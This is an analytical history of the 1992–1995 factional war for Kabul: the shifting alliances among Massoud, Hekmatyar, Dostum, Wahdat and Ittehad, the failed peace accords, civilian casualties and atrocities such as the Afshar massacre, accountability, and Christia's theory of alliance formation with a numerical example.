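Massoud and Dostum drove Hekmatyar's men out of central Kabul in April 1992, but he kept his headquarters at Charasyab, 25 kilometres south of the city. He first bombarded Kabul on 5 and 6 May.

Massoud and Hekmatyar held peace talks on 25 May, and the government agreed to make Hekmatyar himself prime minister, which the Peshawar Accord had not done. The deal lasted less than a week. On 29 May President Mojaddedi's plane came under rocket fire as he returned from Islamabad. According to Human Rights Watch, Mojaddedi blamed Hekmatyar's forces and former agents of Najibullah, and said Hekmatyar had earlier threatened to shoot the plane down.

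Hekmatyar was also still demanding that Dostum's militia leave Kabul. He objected to its communist past, although he had himself joined a communist general's coup attempt in 1990. The militia's departure would also have helped him militarily, since Massoud might not have been able to hold the city without Dostum. By 30 May, Massoud's and Dostum's forces were fighting Hekmatyar's in the south of Kabul, and in early June Hekmatyar's rockets and shells were hitting every part of the city.

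Over the summer Hekmatyar's men settled into a belt of southern suburbs, from Bini Hissar to Chilsatoon, and the countryside behind it. They fought Massoud and Dostum for neighbourhoods at the eastern end of this belt, around Kart-i Nau and the Pul-i Charkhi prison. In August Hekmatyar bombarded the city for three weeks, by far his heaviest attack up to then, but the front lines did not move.

### Ittehad against Wahdat in the west

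A second war began in west Kabul within days of Hekmatyar's expulsion. Sayyaf's Ittehad and Mazari's Wahdat had occupied neighbouring districts there, and each tried to push the other out of streets and public buildings. Both parties nominally supported the new government.

Nobody has established who started the fighting between Ittehad and Wahdat. Some observers told Human Rights Watch that it began when each side's men tore down posters of the other's leader and the arguments turned into gunfights. In his memoirs, General Nabi Azimi, an officer of the old army who was working with the new government, dated the first real battle to 31 May, when gunmen killed four members of Wahdat's leadership near the city's grain silo. Massoud's officials told Wahdat that Sayyaf's men were responsible. Wahdat fighters then stopped the car of a senior Ittehad commander, let it go and fired at it, killing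 a passenger. The two accounts are compatible, since the killings Azimi described could have turned earlier skirmishes into open war.

In July 1992 Wahdat, which had helped Massoud take the capital three months earlier, attacked Jamiat positions, and Massoud's artillery shelled west Kabul in reply. Harakat-e Islami, the smaller Shia party, sometimes fought beside Wahdat. Jamiat commanders, envoys of the president and the International Committee of the Red Cross negotiated occasional ceasefires, which usually collapsed within days.

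Sources disagree about Sayyaf's allegiance in 1992. Human Rights Watch's later history counts Ittehad among the parties under the government, and Ittehad's commanders often met government officials at the defence ministry. But Human Rights Watch (1994), in its review of the previous year, describes Ittehad as aligned with Hekmatyar until January 1993. Dorronsoro (2007), in *Kabul at War (1992-1996)*, also places Sayyaf with the opposition at first, and says he fired rockets at the city alongside Hekmatyar in the summer of 1992. Sayyaf probably belonged to the government formally but fought a separate war against Wahdat, in which either of the larger camps might be useful to him.

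### How the front lines worked

Each faction held a block of districts with infantry and fired over the lines at the others. Massoud's artillery had the best positions, around the airport, in the north-western suburb of Khair Khana and on Television Mountain in the middle of the city. Observers on the mountain spotted enemy guns through binoculars and radioed their locations to the gunners. Massoud and Dostum also had what was left of Najibullah's air force.

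Hekmatyar kept his artillery around Charasyab, in the southern and eastern suburbs, and at the Rishkhor army base. Wahdat had fewer heavy weapons because the old army had had few senior Hazara officers who could bring their units over. Wahdat's men were good at street fighting, where light weapons mattered more.

Medium-range rockets could travel 15 to 20 kilometres, so a faction that lost a district could usually retreat a few kilometres and still hit it. Hekmatyar did this after he was expelled from the centre in April 1992. To stop the shelling, Massoud would have had to capture the launching sites on the outskirts, which were behind defended lines and had open roads to the rear. He had a reserve force for such attacks, with regular pay, uniforms, tanks and jeep-mounted rocket launchers. It tried several times to take Rishkhor and failed.

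Geography also made the factions hard to starve out. Massoud's supplies came from the north, Hekmatyar's from the south and east, and Ittehad's from Paghman, just west of the city. Wahdat was the most exposed, which is one reason control of Darulaman, between its districts and Hekmatyar's, later mattered so much.

Massoud had to guard against Hekmatyar in the south and east while the west was unsettled, and massing troops for an attack on one front left fewer for the others. Faction leaders also had to keep paying their local commanders to stay loyal, because a commander who thought his leader was trying to weaken him could change sides and take his men along.

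Dorronsoro distinguishes two kinds of fighting. Factions sent in infantry to take ground when the balance of power was shifting quickly, but fired rockets without sending infantry when they only wanted to stop a government from establishing itself. He takes the second pattern as proof that the rockets served no military purpose. This may be too strong, since some rockets were aimed at front-line positions and army bases, but it describes the bombardment of August 1992 well. With rockets, a faction far too weak to capture Kabul could make it ungovernable for years.

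Blockades served the same purpose. Hekmatyar controlled the roads to the south and towards Pakistan, and his men regularly stopped convoys, including those of the UN. He subsidised a market at Charasyab to compete with the city's own and exploit the discontent that shortages caused. According to Dorronsoro, the factions in Kabul never agreed on a partition of the city, even informally. The armed groups that divided Beirut during Lebanon's civil war did have a working partition.

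### Wahdat changes sides

Wahdat sided with Hekmatyar in the winter of 1992–93. Accounts differ on the date and on who broke with whom. Dorronsoro writes that Massoud ended his alliance with Wahdat in November 1992 and allied with Ittehad instead. According to the Library of Congress, Wahdat attacked in west Kabul in December because the government had alienated it by trying to take control of the city. Human Rights Watch dates Wahdat's switch to January 1993.

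The break may simply have taken several weeks. Wahdat left the government at the end of 1992 and opened secret talks with Hekmatyar, which led to a formal pact. When Wahdat attacked in December, Dostum's units on the other side of the city briefly supported it, but government forces quickly repulsed both. The shura that elected Rabbani president also agreed to set up a parliament with members from the whole country, after which he won Dostum back for a time.

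Hekmatyar responded to Rabbani's election with a new offensive. His forces began firing rockets on 3 January 1993, and Wahdat joined the battle about a week later, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Afghanistan Faces Disintegration As Rebel Factions Fight Each Other*. A ceasefire broke down on 19 January, when Hekmatyar's forces resumed firing. The bombardment went on until mid-February, by which time only the Italian, Indian and Chinese embassies were still open.

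Massoud now had one enemy outside the city and another, Wahdat, inside it, and he decided to remove Wahdat. He first made secret agreements with dissident Wahdat commanders, who promised to cooperate and to capture Mazari. On 11 February his troops and Sayyaf's attacked and took Afshar, the western district where Wahdat had its headquarters, then massacred civilians there. Mazari escaped, and Wahdat moved its headquarters and kept fighting from the districts it still held.

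Dorronsoro adds that Massoud and Wahdat formed another alliance a few months later. If they did, it must have been brief or local, because Human Rights Watch and the Library of Congress both report that Wahdat was fighting against Massoud in 1993.

### The Islamabad Accord

Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Iran feared that the turmoil would draw them in and pressed the leaders to negotiate. The Pakistani prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, hosted the talks in Islamabad. The head of Saudi intelligence, Prince Turki al-Faisal, and an Iranian deputy foreign minister attended. On 7 March 1993 the leaders signed an agreement, now usually called the Islamabad Accord. Ghafoorzai, Afghanistan's acting envoy to the United Nations, sent the text to the Security Council. His *Letter Dated 17 March 1993 from the Charge d'Affaires A.I* contains the accord and an annex on the division of powers.

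Rabbani would remain president, and Hekmatyar "or his nominee" would be prime minister. The arrangement would last 18 months from 29 December 1992, the day of Rabbani's disputed election, and so end in June 1994. Hekmatyar had two weeks to form a cabinet in consultation with Rabbani and the other party leaders. An election commission would organise a vote for a constituent assembly within eight months of signature. The assembly would write a constitution, and elections for a president and parliament would follow within the 18 months.

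The accord dealt with weapons, which the Peshawar Accord had left out. A Defence Council with two members from each party would take heavy weapons from the parties and could move them out of range of Kabul and other cities. The council would also set up a national army, keep the roads open and prevent state money from going to private armies. The parties agreed to stop fighting at once, release all prisoners and return occupied houses to their owners. A joint commission of the Afghan parties and the Organization of the Islamic Conference, an association of Muslim states, would monitor the ceasefire.

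On paper this agreement was much better than the one of April 1992. It was weakest on command of the army. The accord gave "operational control" of the armed forces to the Defence Council, while the annex gave the president "Supreme Command". The president and the prime minister would consult each other on appointing the military chiefs. Massoud was defence minister at the time. An agency report on the signing, published in The Independent, called his post the most divisive issue and said the leaders had put off a decision on it.

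The document lists eight party representatives, and all but Mohseni of Harakat-e Islami signed it. Rabbani, Hekmatyar, Muhammadi and Gailani signed for their own parties, and Ayatullah Fazil signed for Wahdat. Mojaddedi and Ahmad Shah Ahmadzai, who signed for Ittehad, both added a reservation about the length of the president's term. Khales's and Dostum's parties are not listed. Massoud did not sign, but Rabbani's signature covered him as a Jamiat commander.

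The leaders visited Mecca and the capitals of the three sponsoring countries to show their commitment, but no foreign government had agreed to enforce the terms. The PA-X Peace Agreements Database's *Afghan Peace Accord (Islamabad Accord)* (1993) records no enforcement mechanism and no international force, as with the Peshawar Accord. The joint commission could report ceasefire violations but had no troops to respond to them.

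### Breakdown, and a second attempt at Jalalabad

The ceasefire held for two days. According to the Library of Congress's *The Islamabad and Jalalabad Accords, March-April 1993*, Wahdat then resumed rocketing government areas. Rabbani came under attack when he tried to meet Hekmatyar in a suburb of Kabul. The two men also could not agree on a cabinet. Rabbani wanted a veto over Hekmatyar's choices. Hekmatyar wanted Massoud out of the government and wanted commissions of all the parties to run defence, the interior and foreign affairs.

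On 24 April Hekmatyar launched a major attack, which lasted until mid-May. Human Rights Watch dates the breakdown of the ceasefire to 11 May instead, perhaps because the fighting grew much worse then.

The council of commanders that governed Jalalabad invited all the party leaders to a new conference and kept them in the building for three weeks, under strong public pressure to settle. On 18 May (20 May in Human Rights Watch's account) they agreed to restore most of the Islamabad terms, but to put the two ministries that controlled armed men under commissions. Hekmatyar would chair the interior ministry's commission, with two commissioners from every province, and Rabbani would chair a similar one for defence. Massoud formally resigned as minister. The Library of Congress calls the scheme a "charade" designed to swamp his authority.

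Massoud gave up the title but kept control of the army. Hekmatyar, now prime minister, spent his term at Charasyab, an artillery base outside Kabul, instead of moving into the capital. The Library of Congress attributes this to his caution and his preference for the base, where many of the people he needed for government business refused to go. Human Rights Watch blames continuing opposition from Massoud's forces and sometimes Dostum's. The dispute over the ministries was still unresolved in mid-November.

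The government suffered its first significant setbacks during the spring fighting, when it lost ground in Darulaman and nearby parts of southern Kabul. Wahdat persuaded some of Mohseni's men in Harakat to defect, and more units of the old army also changed sides. One commander's collapse in Darulaman let Wahdat roughly triple its stock of weapons. The district also linked Wahdat's part of the city more closely with Hekmatyar's. Defections seem to have mattered at least as much as assaults here, which supports Christia's view.

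The government was doing better outside the city. In April Massoud consolidated his hold on the Shomali plain, the northern approach to Kabul. Ismail Khan, Jamiat's commander in Herat, extended his authority into much of Helmand province by allying with local Pashtun commanders, and drove out forces allied with Hekmatyar.

### Dostum joins Hekmatyar

For the rest of 1993, the fighting around Kabul mostly subsided to occasional rocket fire, except in the west, where Ittehad and Wahdat fought heavily over the place of Islamic law in the proposed constitution. Sayyaf chaired the commission drafting the constitution.

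Dostum spent these months deciding what to do. He visited Kabul in July and met both Massoud and Hekmatyar. He was rumoured to be running out of money for his large army in Mazar-i-Sharif, and to have fallen out with Sayyid Mansor, the Ismaili militia leader who had joined his revolt in 1992. In August Massoud made a cautious approach to Hekmatyar, and for a while almost any alliance seemed possible.

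In January 1994 Dostum and Hekmatyar attacked together, in Kabul and against Massoud's territory in the north-east. They and Wahdat formed an alliance called the Shura-i Hamahangi (Coordination Council). Less than two years earlier, Hekmatyar had cited the presence of Dostum's men to justify shelling Kabul.

After losing Dostum as an ally, Massoud had enemies in the centre of Kabul as well as in the south and west, because Dostum's men were already inside the city and held the old fortress of Bala Hissar. Massoud also lost his near-monopoly of the air when Dostum's planes began bombing his positions. Hekmatyar gained better access to heavy weapons and built an airstrip south of Kabul for supply flights.

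On paper the three allies were probably much stronger than Massoud and Sayyaf, but they failed to break Massoud's lines in five months of the worst fighting since Najibullah's fall. In June Massoud counterattacked, driving Dostum's men out of their strongholds in the city and taking hundreds of prisoners. The other two allies kept shelling Kabul from the positions they still held, and the front lines stabilized again. In the winter Hekmatyar tightened his blockade, which was partly meant to drive people out of the city.

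By October 1994 the factions were divided over currency as well. Rabbani's government issued a new 5,000-afghani note that month, but Hekmatyar's party refused to use it, and Dostum had his own notes printed in Uzbekistan.

### The provinces

Most of the country was quieter than the capital. Dorronsoro writes that military activity fell significantly in most provinces after April 1992, and that rebuilding began in some of them, notably around Herat and Ghazni. He adds that foreign journalists could work easily in Kabul and reported mainly on events there, which gave their readers a distorted picture of the war. Hundreds of thousands of refugees returned from Pakistan in 1993, while people were fleeing the capital.

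Regional governments had formed around several large cities, and each traded mainly with the nearest foreign country: Herat with Iran, Mazar-i-Sharif with Uzbekistan, and Jalalabad and Kandahar with Pakistan. According to Dorronsoro, a minister in Kabul controlled little more than the ministry building.

Herat and Mazar-i-Sharif kept a working administration, and each had one commander far stronger than his neighbours. In Herat, Ismail Khan stayed out of the fighting in Kabul. He was far away and busy establishing himself in the west, and his relations with Massoud were worsening although they belonged to the same party. In Mazar-i-Sharif, Dostum's forces were so much stronger that Wahdat and Jamiat accepted a stable division of power under him. Relief agencies treated both cities as comparatively safe. After gunmen killed three UN workers and a Dutch engineer on the road to Jalalabad in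 February 1993, the UN withdrew its staff from Jalalabad and Kandahar but kept operating from Mazar-i-Sharif and Herat.

Despite this calm, local commanders around Mazar-i-Sharif still kidnapped people for ransom, looted villages and murdered political rivals. Dostum's alliance with Hekmatyar then brought the war to the city itself, where fighting between Dostum's men and Massoud's allies killed hundreds in 1994. A dominant commander could keep the peace among the factions in his own region only until he went to war with one of them elsewhere.

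Areas without a dominant commander varied more. Jalalabad's governor, Haji Qadir, headed a fragile coalition of commanders and had a large stake in smuggling across the Pakistani border, and he stayed neutral in the struggle for Kabul. The coalition kept order much of the time, but in October 1993 fierce fighting between rival leaders temporarily blocked the road to Kabul and caused food shortages there. In Kandahar small armed groups fought over the proceeds of extortion. Many other commanders set up their own checkpoints and answered to nobody. Jalalabad's example suggests a province could be fairly quiet without a dominant commander, though less reliably than Herat.

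### The positions in early 1995

The stalemate in Kabul ended when a new army, the Taliban, arrived from outside. They had taken Kandahar in late 1994 and were moving north. In early February 1995, according to the Library of Congress, they and Massoud's army trapped Hekmatyar's headquarters between them. He fled east towards Jalalabad on 14 or 15 February and left behind a large arsenal, much of which the Taliban seized. After his blockade ended, the price of corn in Kabul fell by half.

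Massoud at first had some sympathy for the Taliban because they were enemies of Hekmatyar. But the Taliban's advance brought them to the southern edge of the city and left Wahdat surrounded in the west without its main ally. When Massoud attacked in March, Mazari turned to the Taliban and let their fighters into Wahdat's lines. The decision split his party, and some of his men joined Massoud, who drove the rest of Wahdat and the Taliban out of west Kabul. The retreating Taliban took Mazari with them, and he died in their custody.

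For the first time since April 1992, Massoud controlled all of Kabul. Dorronsoro believes that, without the Taliban, he might have gone on to negotiate with the Pashtun parties of the south and rebuild a state. Massoud had been gaining on his rivals in the city since June 1994, but Hekmatyar's rocket batteries were still in place when the Taliban attacked them from behind. Dostum still ruled most of the north and Ismail Khan the west, while the Taliban held Kandahar and much of the south.

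## What the fighting did to Kabul and its people

By March 1995, when Massoud finally held all of Kabul, three years of war had ruined much of it. The fighting killed and wounded a great many civilians, drove others out of the city, and wrecked homes, hospitals and power lines. The scale is hard to establish because nobody kept a full count. Afghanistan had no functioning news service of its own, few aid groups were working there, and no foreign human rights monitors were present.

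Most of the evidence comes from two investigations. Human Rights Watch's covers only Kabul, from April 1992 to March 1993, and draws on interviews conducted about a decade later with more than 150 people, including victims, journalists, hospital staff and former members of the factions. Amnesty International's *International Responsibility for Human Rights Disaster* (1995) covers the whole country up to mid-1995 and relies mainly on interviews with Afghans who had fled to Pakistan. Such interviews are good evidence of the kinds of abuse and who committed them, but they cannot show how many people died, so both organisations used figures from hospitals, UN officials and reporters.

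### Counting the dead and wounded

The figures below also draw on Human Rights Watch's *The Battle for Kabul*, the central chapter of its investigation, and on two of its yearbooks, *World Report 1993* (1993) and *World Report 1994* (1994). All the figures are for Kabul and its surroundings.

| Period | Killed | Wounded | Source and basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early May 1992 | At least 73 | No figure | Human Rights Watch yearbook; most were civilians |
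| First week of June 1992 | 100 | 400 | Health officials, cited by Human Rights Watch |
| August 1992 | 1,800–2,500 | Thousands | UN report and interviews with former UN officials, cited by Human Rights Watch |
| 19 January to early February 1993 | 800 | 3,500–4,000 | Medical staff, cited by Human Rights Watch |
| 19 January to 12 February 1993 | About 5,000 | No figure | One hospital doctor's estimate, including fighters, cited by Human Rights Watch |
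| 19 January to 8 March 1993 | Some 1,000 | No figure | Human Rights Watch yearbook |
| From 11 May 1993 | Over 700 | No figure | Human Rights Watch yearbook |
| 12 September to 12 October 1994 | Up to 800 | Over 17,000 | An unnamed estimate, cited by Amnesty International |
| 21–24 October 1994 | At least 95 | Over 290 | Amnesty International; shelling of residential areas |
| April 1992 to mid-1995 | Over 25,000 | No figure | Amnesty International; civilians who died in artillery attacks |

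The death tolls for August 1992 agree well. The yearbook, published a few months later, put the dead at over 2,000, and the later range includes that figure. Estimates for single days are much less reliable. Jamilurrahman Kamgar, a Kabul resident who kept a diary, thought a thousand people might have died on 11 August alone, which would be about half the month's total.

The highest death toll given for early 1993 is about six times the lowest. Medical staff counted only the dead they knew of, and pointed out that most families did not bring bodies to hospitals or report deaths. The doctor who put the toll at 5,000 was estimating for the whole city. The yearbook's figure of about 1,000 is probably too low, since it covers a longer period than the hospital count and includes the heavy fighting of mid-February.

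The estimate for September and October 1994 also looks odd, because it implies 21 wounded for every person killed, compared with three to five in the other counts that include both numbers. It either leaves out many of the dead or counts people with very light injuries among the wounded.

Amnesty does not explain how it reached its total of 25,000. The episodes in the table add up to roughly 4,500 to 9,300 dead, so most of the total must come from the months between them, above all from the first half of 1994, when the fighting was at its worst. The total is plausible, but nobody can reconstruct it from the published counts. Amnesty's total also excludes fighters, people shot at close range, and everyone who died in the last year before the Taliban took the city. Human Rights Watch's summary that the first year left tens of thousands of civilians "killed and injured" combines the dead with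 the wounded and does not contradict Amnesty's total.

The UN estimated that half a million people fled Kabul in the summer of 1992. Many of them put up tents along the roads outside the city.

### Rockets and shells

Hekmatyar's bombardment killed more people than any other kind of attack in the first year, partly because his men fired Sakr and other unguided rockets, which nobody can aim at a particular building. But they also had D-30 howitzers, which are fairly precise, and crews with foreign training. BBC film from May 1992 shows these guns hitting military positions accurately. General Azimi wrote in his memoirs that Hekmatyar could have hit military targets but preferred to fire on civilians, to turn them against Rabbani and Massoud.

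Azimi, who worked with the government, was not a neutral witness, but journalists and hospital staff described the same pattern. Shells landed all over the city, week after week, although Hekmatyar had observers inside Kabul who could have corrected the aim. Human Rights Watch concluded that his forces treated all of Kabul as one target, which is a war crime.

Massoud's side also shelled civilians. His men mounted rocket launchers designed for helicopters on tank turrets, where the launchers had no sights. The gunners fired from Television Mountain into the mostly Hazara districts below. A hospital worker said they shot at anything moving on one main street, "even a cat". A photojournalist who visited the post thought some of the gunners were simply bored.

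According to Amnesty, every faction justified bombing residential areas by saying the people there supported a rival. In 1993, reportedly for this reason, shells hit a crowd at a bus stop and killed or wounded more than 80 people. Witnesses said the gunmen who controlled the area then robbed the dead. Both Hezb-e Islami and government forces used cluster bombs.

### The collapse of services

Kabul had come through the Soviet war largely intact. The August 1992 bombardment destroyed hundreds of homes, badly damaged the water and electricity networks and burned two years' supply of fuel. It also hit the Red Cross headquarters and at least two Red Cross hospitals. On 13 August one of the hospitals had 353 patients for 300 beds, and 38 of the wounded died before anyone could treat them. A week later the head of the UN mission said the city had been without water and power for nearly a week.

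The front lines hardly moved that autumn, but conditions did not recover. In November Hekmatyar's men and other guerrillas barricaded the power station at Sarobi, about 50 kilometres to the east, which cut off the city's electricity and the water supply that depended on it. On 23 November the food minister reported that the city's food and fuel depots were empty. The Red Cross handed its hospital over to the government because it feared for its staff. Hospitals came under fire again in August 1994, when direct hits on three of them killed more than 30 patients.

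Ittehad and Wahdat fought over individual buildings in west Kabul, leaving little of them standing, and much of the area was still in ruins in mid-2005. Human Rights Watch describes the physical damage but does not give the share of housing lost.

### Abductions and sexual violence

Ittehad and Wahdat began seizing civilians in May 1992. At checkpoints their men determined people's ethnicity from their identity papers, or from their faces and accents. Ittehad took Hazaras, and Wahdat took Pashtuns, Tajiks and other non-Hazaras. Both held captives for ransom or exchange, often in shipping containers, and tortured many of them. In early June commanders from other factions arranged a large prisoner exchange, but it collapsed when each side saw what the other had done to its people.

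Mazari admitted that his men were holding Pashtun civilians and said that Ittehad had started it. When asked about Hazara captives, Sayyaf did not deny holding them and accused Wahdat of working for Iran.

The best count of abductions comes from Afghan aid workers who collected cases between 1993 and 1995 and published 671 of them, mostly from west Kabul. One of the researchers said that families had reported more than 1,000 people missing in the first year, and that the book included only cases with some detail about the kidnapping. The book focused on Hazara victims, so it probably omits more of Wahdat's captives than of Ittehad's. Human Rights Watch believes that the two factions abducted thousands of people in that year and killed most of those who never returned. The abductions continued for as long as the fighting did. When government troops captured a Wahdat detention centre in March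 1995, they reportedly found about 1,500 prisoners, 150 of them women.

Rape is even harder to count, because families usually denied it out of shame. Human Rights Watch could not interview any victims from 1992–93, so it relied on health workers, journalists and former officials, who described rapes by men from Jamiat, Hezb-e Islami, Wahdat and Dostum's militia. Amnesty did speak to victims, and concluded that most leaders apparently condoned rape as a way to terrorise conquered areas and reward their soldiers. After government troops took the Karte Seh district from Wahdat in March 1995, medical workers confirmed six rapes and thought the real number was much higher.

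### The Afshar operation

The February 1993 attack on Afshar, the mostly Hazara district around Wahdat's headquarters, combined shelling, looting and the abduction of people for their ethnicity. The headquarters stood at the foot of a mountain whose peak Wahdat also held. The fullest study of the war's atrocities besides Human Rights Watch's is *Casting Shadows*, by the Afghanistan Justice Project, an independent group founded in 2001 to document war crimes by all sides. According to *Casting Shadows*, Massoud wanted to capture the headquarters and Mazari, and to link his territory in the centre with Ittehad's in the west.

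Massoud met senior commanders of Jamiat and Ittehad two days before the attack and again the night before. Sayyaf reportedly held his own meeting in Paghman. Mohammad Qasim Fahim, who ran the government's intelligence service for Massoud, had his agents pay several commanders of Harakat-e Islami to let the attackers through their posts. From 7 to 10 February, shells fell on Afshar's houses. A few residents had left after friends or relatives in the militias warned them of the attack, but most had no warning.

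Early on 11 February, Jamiat's troops seized the peak, and both factions opened fire on the area around the foot of the mountain. The first Ittehad soldiers entered from the west at about 10 a.m. Wahdat's fighters fled south and left the residents behind, while Jamiat held the roads in and out. One resident said that men on the peak fired rockets that afternoon into a street full of fleeing families, and that he counted 17 bodies there.

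Ittehad's soldiers separated Hazara men from their families and took them away. They shot some people in their homes and stabbed others in the street. The attacks continued through 12 February, while Massoud met Rabbani, Sayyaf, Fahim and others at the Hotel Intercontinental. The soldiers made captives bury the dead and load the contents of houses onto trucks bound for Paghman. One man told Human Rights Watch that Ittehad then kept him as a labourer at its mountain posts for three years. Some Jamiat soldiers also detained Hazaras at checkpoints.

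The attack exposed crimes by Wahdat too. An Ittehad soldier said he found piles of dead prisoners in the captured headquarters, women who said their captors had raped them, and about 25 men who had gone insane from torture. He is the only witness, and he fought against Wahdat.

After pressure from Shia leaders, the government set up a commission in the summer of 1993 to record the losses so that it could pay compensation. Families reported about 800 arrests. Commission officials said that Ittehad later released 80 to 200 of them for ransom and that 700 to 750 never came back. The numbers do not quite add up, and the commission's papers were lost when the Taliban captured Kabul. The officials also counted 70 to 80 killings in the streets and about 5,000 looted houses. Human Rights Watch's *Afghanistan's Afshar Agonies Remembered* (2015) gives similar figures of some 80 summary executions and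 more than 700 kidnappings in three days.

Other totals are further apart. Danishju's *Two Decades On, Kabul Residents Seek Justice for War Crimes* reports 300 deaths in a single day. Fekrat's anniversary blog post, *The Afshar massacre* (2026), puts the dead at 1,500 to 2,000. The gap depends partly on whether a count includes the missing and those killed by shelling. If nearly all the missing died, the commission's figures imply about 800 deaths, excluding those from shelling. That is the best-supported estimate, although the commission's members came from Wahdat and Harakat.

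International law holds commanders responsible for crimes they order and, if they had effective control of the troops, for crimes they knew or had reason to know about and did not try to prevent or punish. The Afghanistan Justice Project found both Massoud and Sayyaf responsible under this standard for abuses at Afshar. The fighting was barely two kilometres from the command post and the field commanders had radios, so the general commander must have known of the abuses as soon as they began. The group could not link individual commanders to particular killings or rapes, but it did identify several who led troops in the attack. Human Rights Watch reached much the same view of Sayyaf. It was more cautious about how far Massoud's commanders were responsible for Ittehad's men, which depends on whether they actually commanded them.

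### Were the fighters out of control?

In May 1992 a senior Jamiat official dismissed the looting by saying that every society has thieves. There is some evidence for this view. One of Massoud's former officials told Human Rights Watch that a commander had kept his soldiers' pay, so they robbed people. During the Afshar attack, one officer told his men to leave civilians alone, and others openly disagreed with him.

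But indiscipline cannot explain most of the damage. The bombardment of August 1992 needed trained crews, a chief artillery officer and weeks of ammunition. Afshar was a planned operation, with trucks to carry away the loot. Sayyaf could also have prisoners freed; when one captive's relative appealed to him in 1992, he had a minister write an order, and the local commander obeyed it. Human Rights Watch found a similar hierarchy in every faction, though family and tribal ties often blurred it. It judged many of the abuses "avoidable, not unstoppable".

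Amnesty could not find any case in which a leader had even reprimanded a fighter for abuses. It blamed the system of alliances, in which senior commanders gave junior ones weapons and money in return for loyalty and did not discipline them for fear of losing them. This is compatible with Human Rights Watch's findings. The leaders had enough control to launch offensives and release captives, but they would not risk a useful commander's loyalty by punishing him. Competition among the victors made abuses more likely, but the leaders were responsible for tolerating them.

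### Comparison with the Soviet years

The civil war killed far fewer people than the Soviet war. Human Rights Watch estimates that the Soviet occupation killed well over one million people, or more than 110,000 a year across the country, and displaced over seven million. Amnesty's figure for Kabul during the civil war works out to about 8,000 deaths a year. A national toll several times higher would still be well below that of the 1980s. The countryside, where Soviet aircraft had destroyed crops and livestock, was mostly calmer than before, but many refugees came home to mined land. The Red Cross reported that mine injuries tripled after April 1992.

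Similar abuses had taken place before 1992. Soviet and Afghan government forces had bombed civilians and tortured prisoners, and mujahideen groups had killed captives. Kabul's main prison had been the site of mass executions.

Living in the capital became more dangerous. Under Najibullah, Kabul had been one of the safer places in the country, apart from mujahideen rocket attacks and the secret police. After April 1992, several armies fought over it street by street. One faction's shells could destroy a family's home, and another faction's men could seize a son at a checkpoint. With no authority above the factions, families had to bargain with the men who had taken their relatives.

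### Accountability

Very few people have faced trial for any of this. Najibullah's fall exposed mass graves near Kabul and Herat, but people closed them again as the war continued. After the Taliban lost power in 2001, many of the accused commanders returned to office. In 2005 Human Rights Watch listed Sayyaf as an adviser to President Hamid Karzai, Dostum as a senior defence official and Karim Khalili, Mazari's former deputy, as a vice-president. Fahim had been defence minister until 2004.

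Most Afghans seem to have disagreed with officials who argued that trials would endanger the peace. When the country's human rights commission surveyed 4,151 people in 2004, 76 per cent said that bringing war criminals to justice would make the country more stable, and fewer than 8 per cent said the opposite. Human Rights Watch proposed a special court with a majority of foreign judges, but the government never created one. In 2007 parliament, where several former commanders had seats, passed an amnesty for the parties to the earlier wars. The government promised Hekmatyar immunity in a 2016 peace deal.

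There have been two notable exceptions. The Afghan government executed Abdullah Shah, an Ittehad commander, in 2004. Zardad, one of Hekmatyar's commanders, had moved to Britain, where a London jury convicted him in 2005 of conspiring to torture people and take hostages in Afghanistan.

The Taliban have ruled again since 2021 and are very unlikely to give their old enemies a fair trial in Kabul. The International Criminal Court cannot try crimes from the civil war, because its jurisdiction over Afghanistan begins in 2003. Massoud, Mazari, Rabbani and Fahim were all dead by October 2025, when the UN Human Rights Council agreed to set up a body that will collect evidence of serious crimes in Afghanistan but have no power to try anyone.

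## The argument from relative power: why allies could not trust a shared victory

Wahdat and Dostum both helped Massoud take Kabul in April 1992, but within two years both had joined Hekmatyar against him. When they switched, Massoud's side held most of the capital and Hekmatyar's was shelling it. Christia argues in *Alliance Formation in Civil Wars* (2012) that factions pick and drop allies according to relative power in civil wars with several sides, not only in Afghanistan. If she is right, a victory without a dominant faction can lead to a long war among the victors even when all of them would prefer a fair division.

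### The premises

In Christia's account, a faction wants to be on the winning side and to have as much power as possible in the state that follows. These aims conflict, because a large alliance is more likely to win but has to divide the gains among more partners. The best compromise is a minimum winning coalition, an alliance with no more partners than it needs to win.

The partners also need to agree on who gets what, and nobody above them can enforce the agreement, just as nobody had undertaken to enforce the Islamabad Accord. The strongest partner has good reason to treat its allies well while it needs them to defeat the enemy, but it loses that reason after the victory. A leader may make a promise sincerely and still be unable to show that he will want to keep it a year later. The Peshawar Accord ran into this commitment problem, in which the stronger side cannot bind itself to keep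 a deal that would benefit both.

A weak partner therefore has reason to fear its own side's victory, because its stronger allies could then violently purge or permanently subordinate it. Christia argues that such a partner will often prefer to defect and prolong the war. Political scientists call this balancing, which means joining the weaker side to stop the strongest group from dominating.

The exception is a war in which one group can win even if the others combine against it. Because its victory looks certain, the others do best to join it early and hope for good terms, which is called bandwagoning. In a war without such a group, Christia expects defections and new alliances to continue until something changes the balance decisively.

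Her argument depends as much on the lack of an enforcer as on the lack of a dominant faction. In her summary, groups will side with the likely winner as long as they have a credible guarantee that it will not strip them of power. If a foreign army could give that guarantee, her argument would not explain why several roughly equal victors would fight.

Factions can also break up from within, which Christia treats as a second source of realignment. Most consist of smaller groups with their own local leaders, often from different regions and with quarrels older than the war. Factions hold together better than alliances because their members trust each other more and have established ways to punish disloyalty. But defeats usually hurt some groups more than others, and the leaders who suffer most may leave or try to take over. Either move changes the faction's strength, so its allies and enemies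 reconsider their own positions.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Factions A, B, C and D have strengths of 40, 30, 20 and 10. An alliance needs a combined strength of more than 50 to win, and its members divide the gains in proportion to their strength.

| Strengths | Alliance | Total | C's share of the gains | Balance inside the alliance after victory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
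| A 40, B 30, C 20, D 10 | A and C | 60 | One third | A has 40, C has 20 |
| A 40, B 30, C 20, D 10 | B, C and D | 60 | One third | B has 30, C and D together have 30 |
| A 30, B 40, C 20, D 10 | B, C and D | 70 | Two sevenths | B has 40, C and D together have 30 |
| A 30, B 40, C 20, D 10 | A, C and D | 60 | One third | A has 30, C and D together have 30 |

C can win either with A or with both B and D, and its nominal share of the gains is one third in each case. But after a victory with A, C would face a partner twice its size and have no other ally to turn to. After a victory with B and D, it could still combine with D to match B, so C joins B and D. They also want C, because B would get half the gains in this alliance but only three sevenths in an alliance with A, and D cannot win with only A as an ally.

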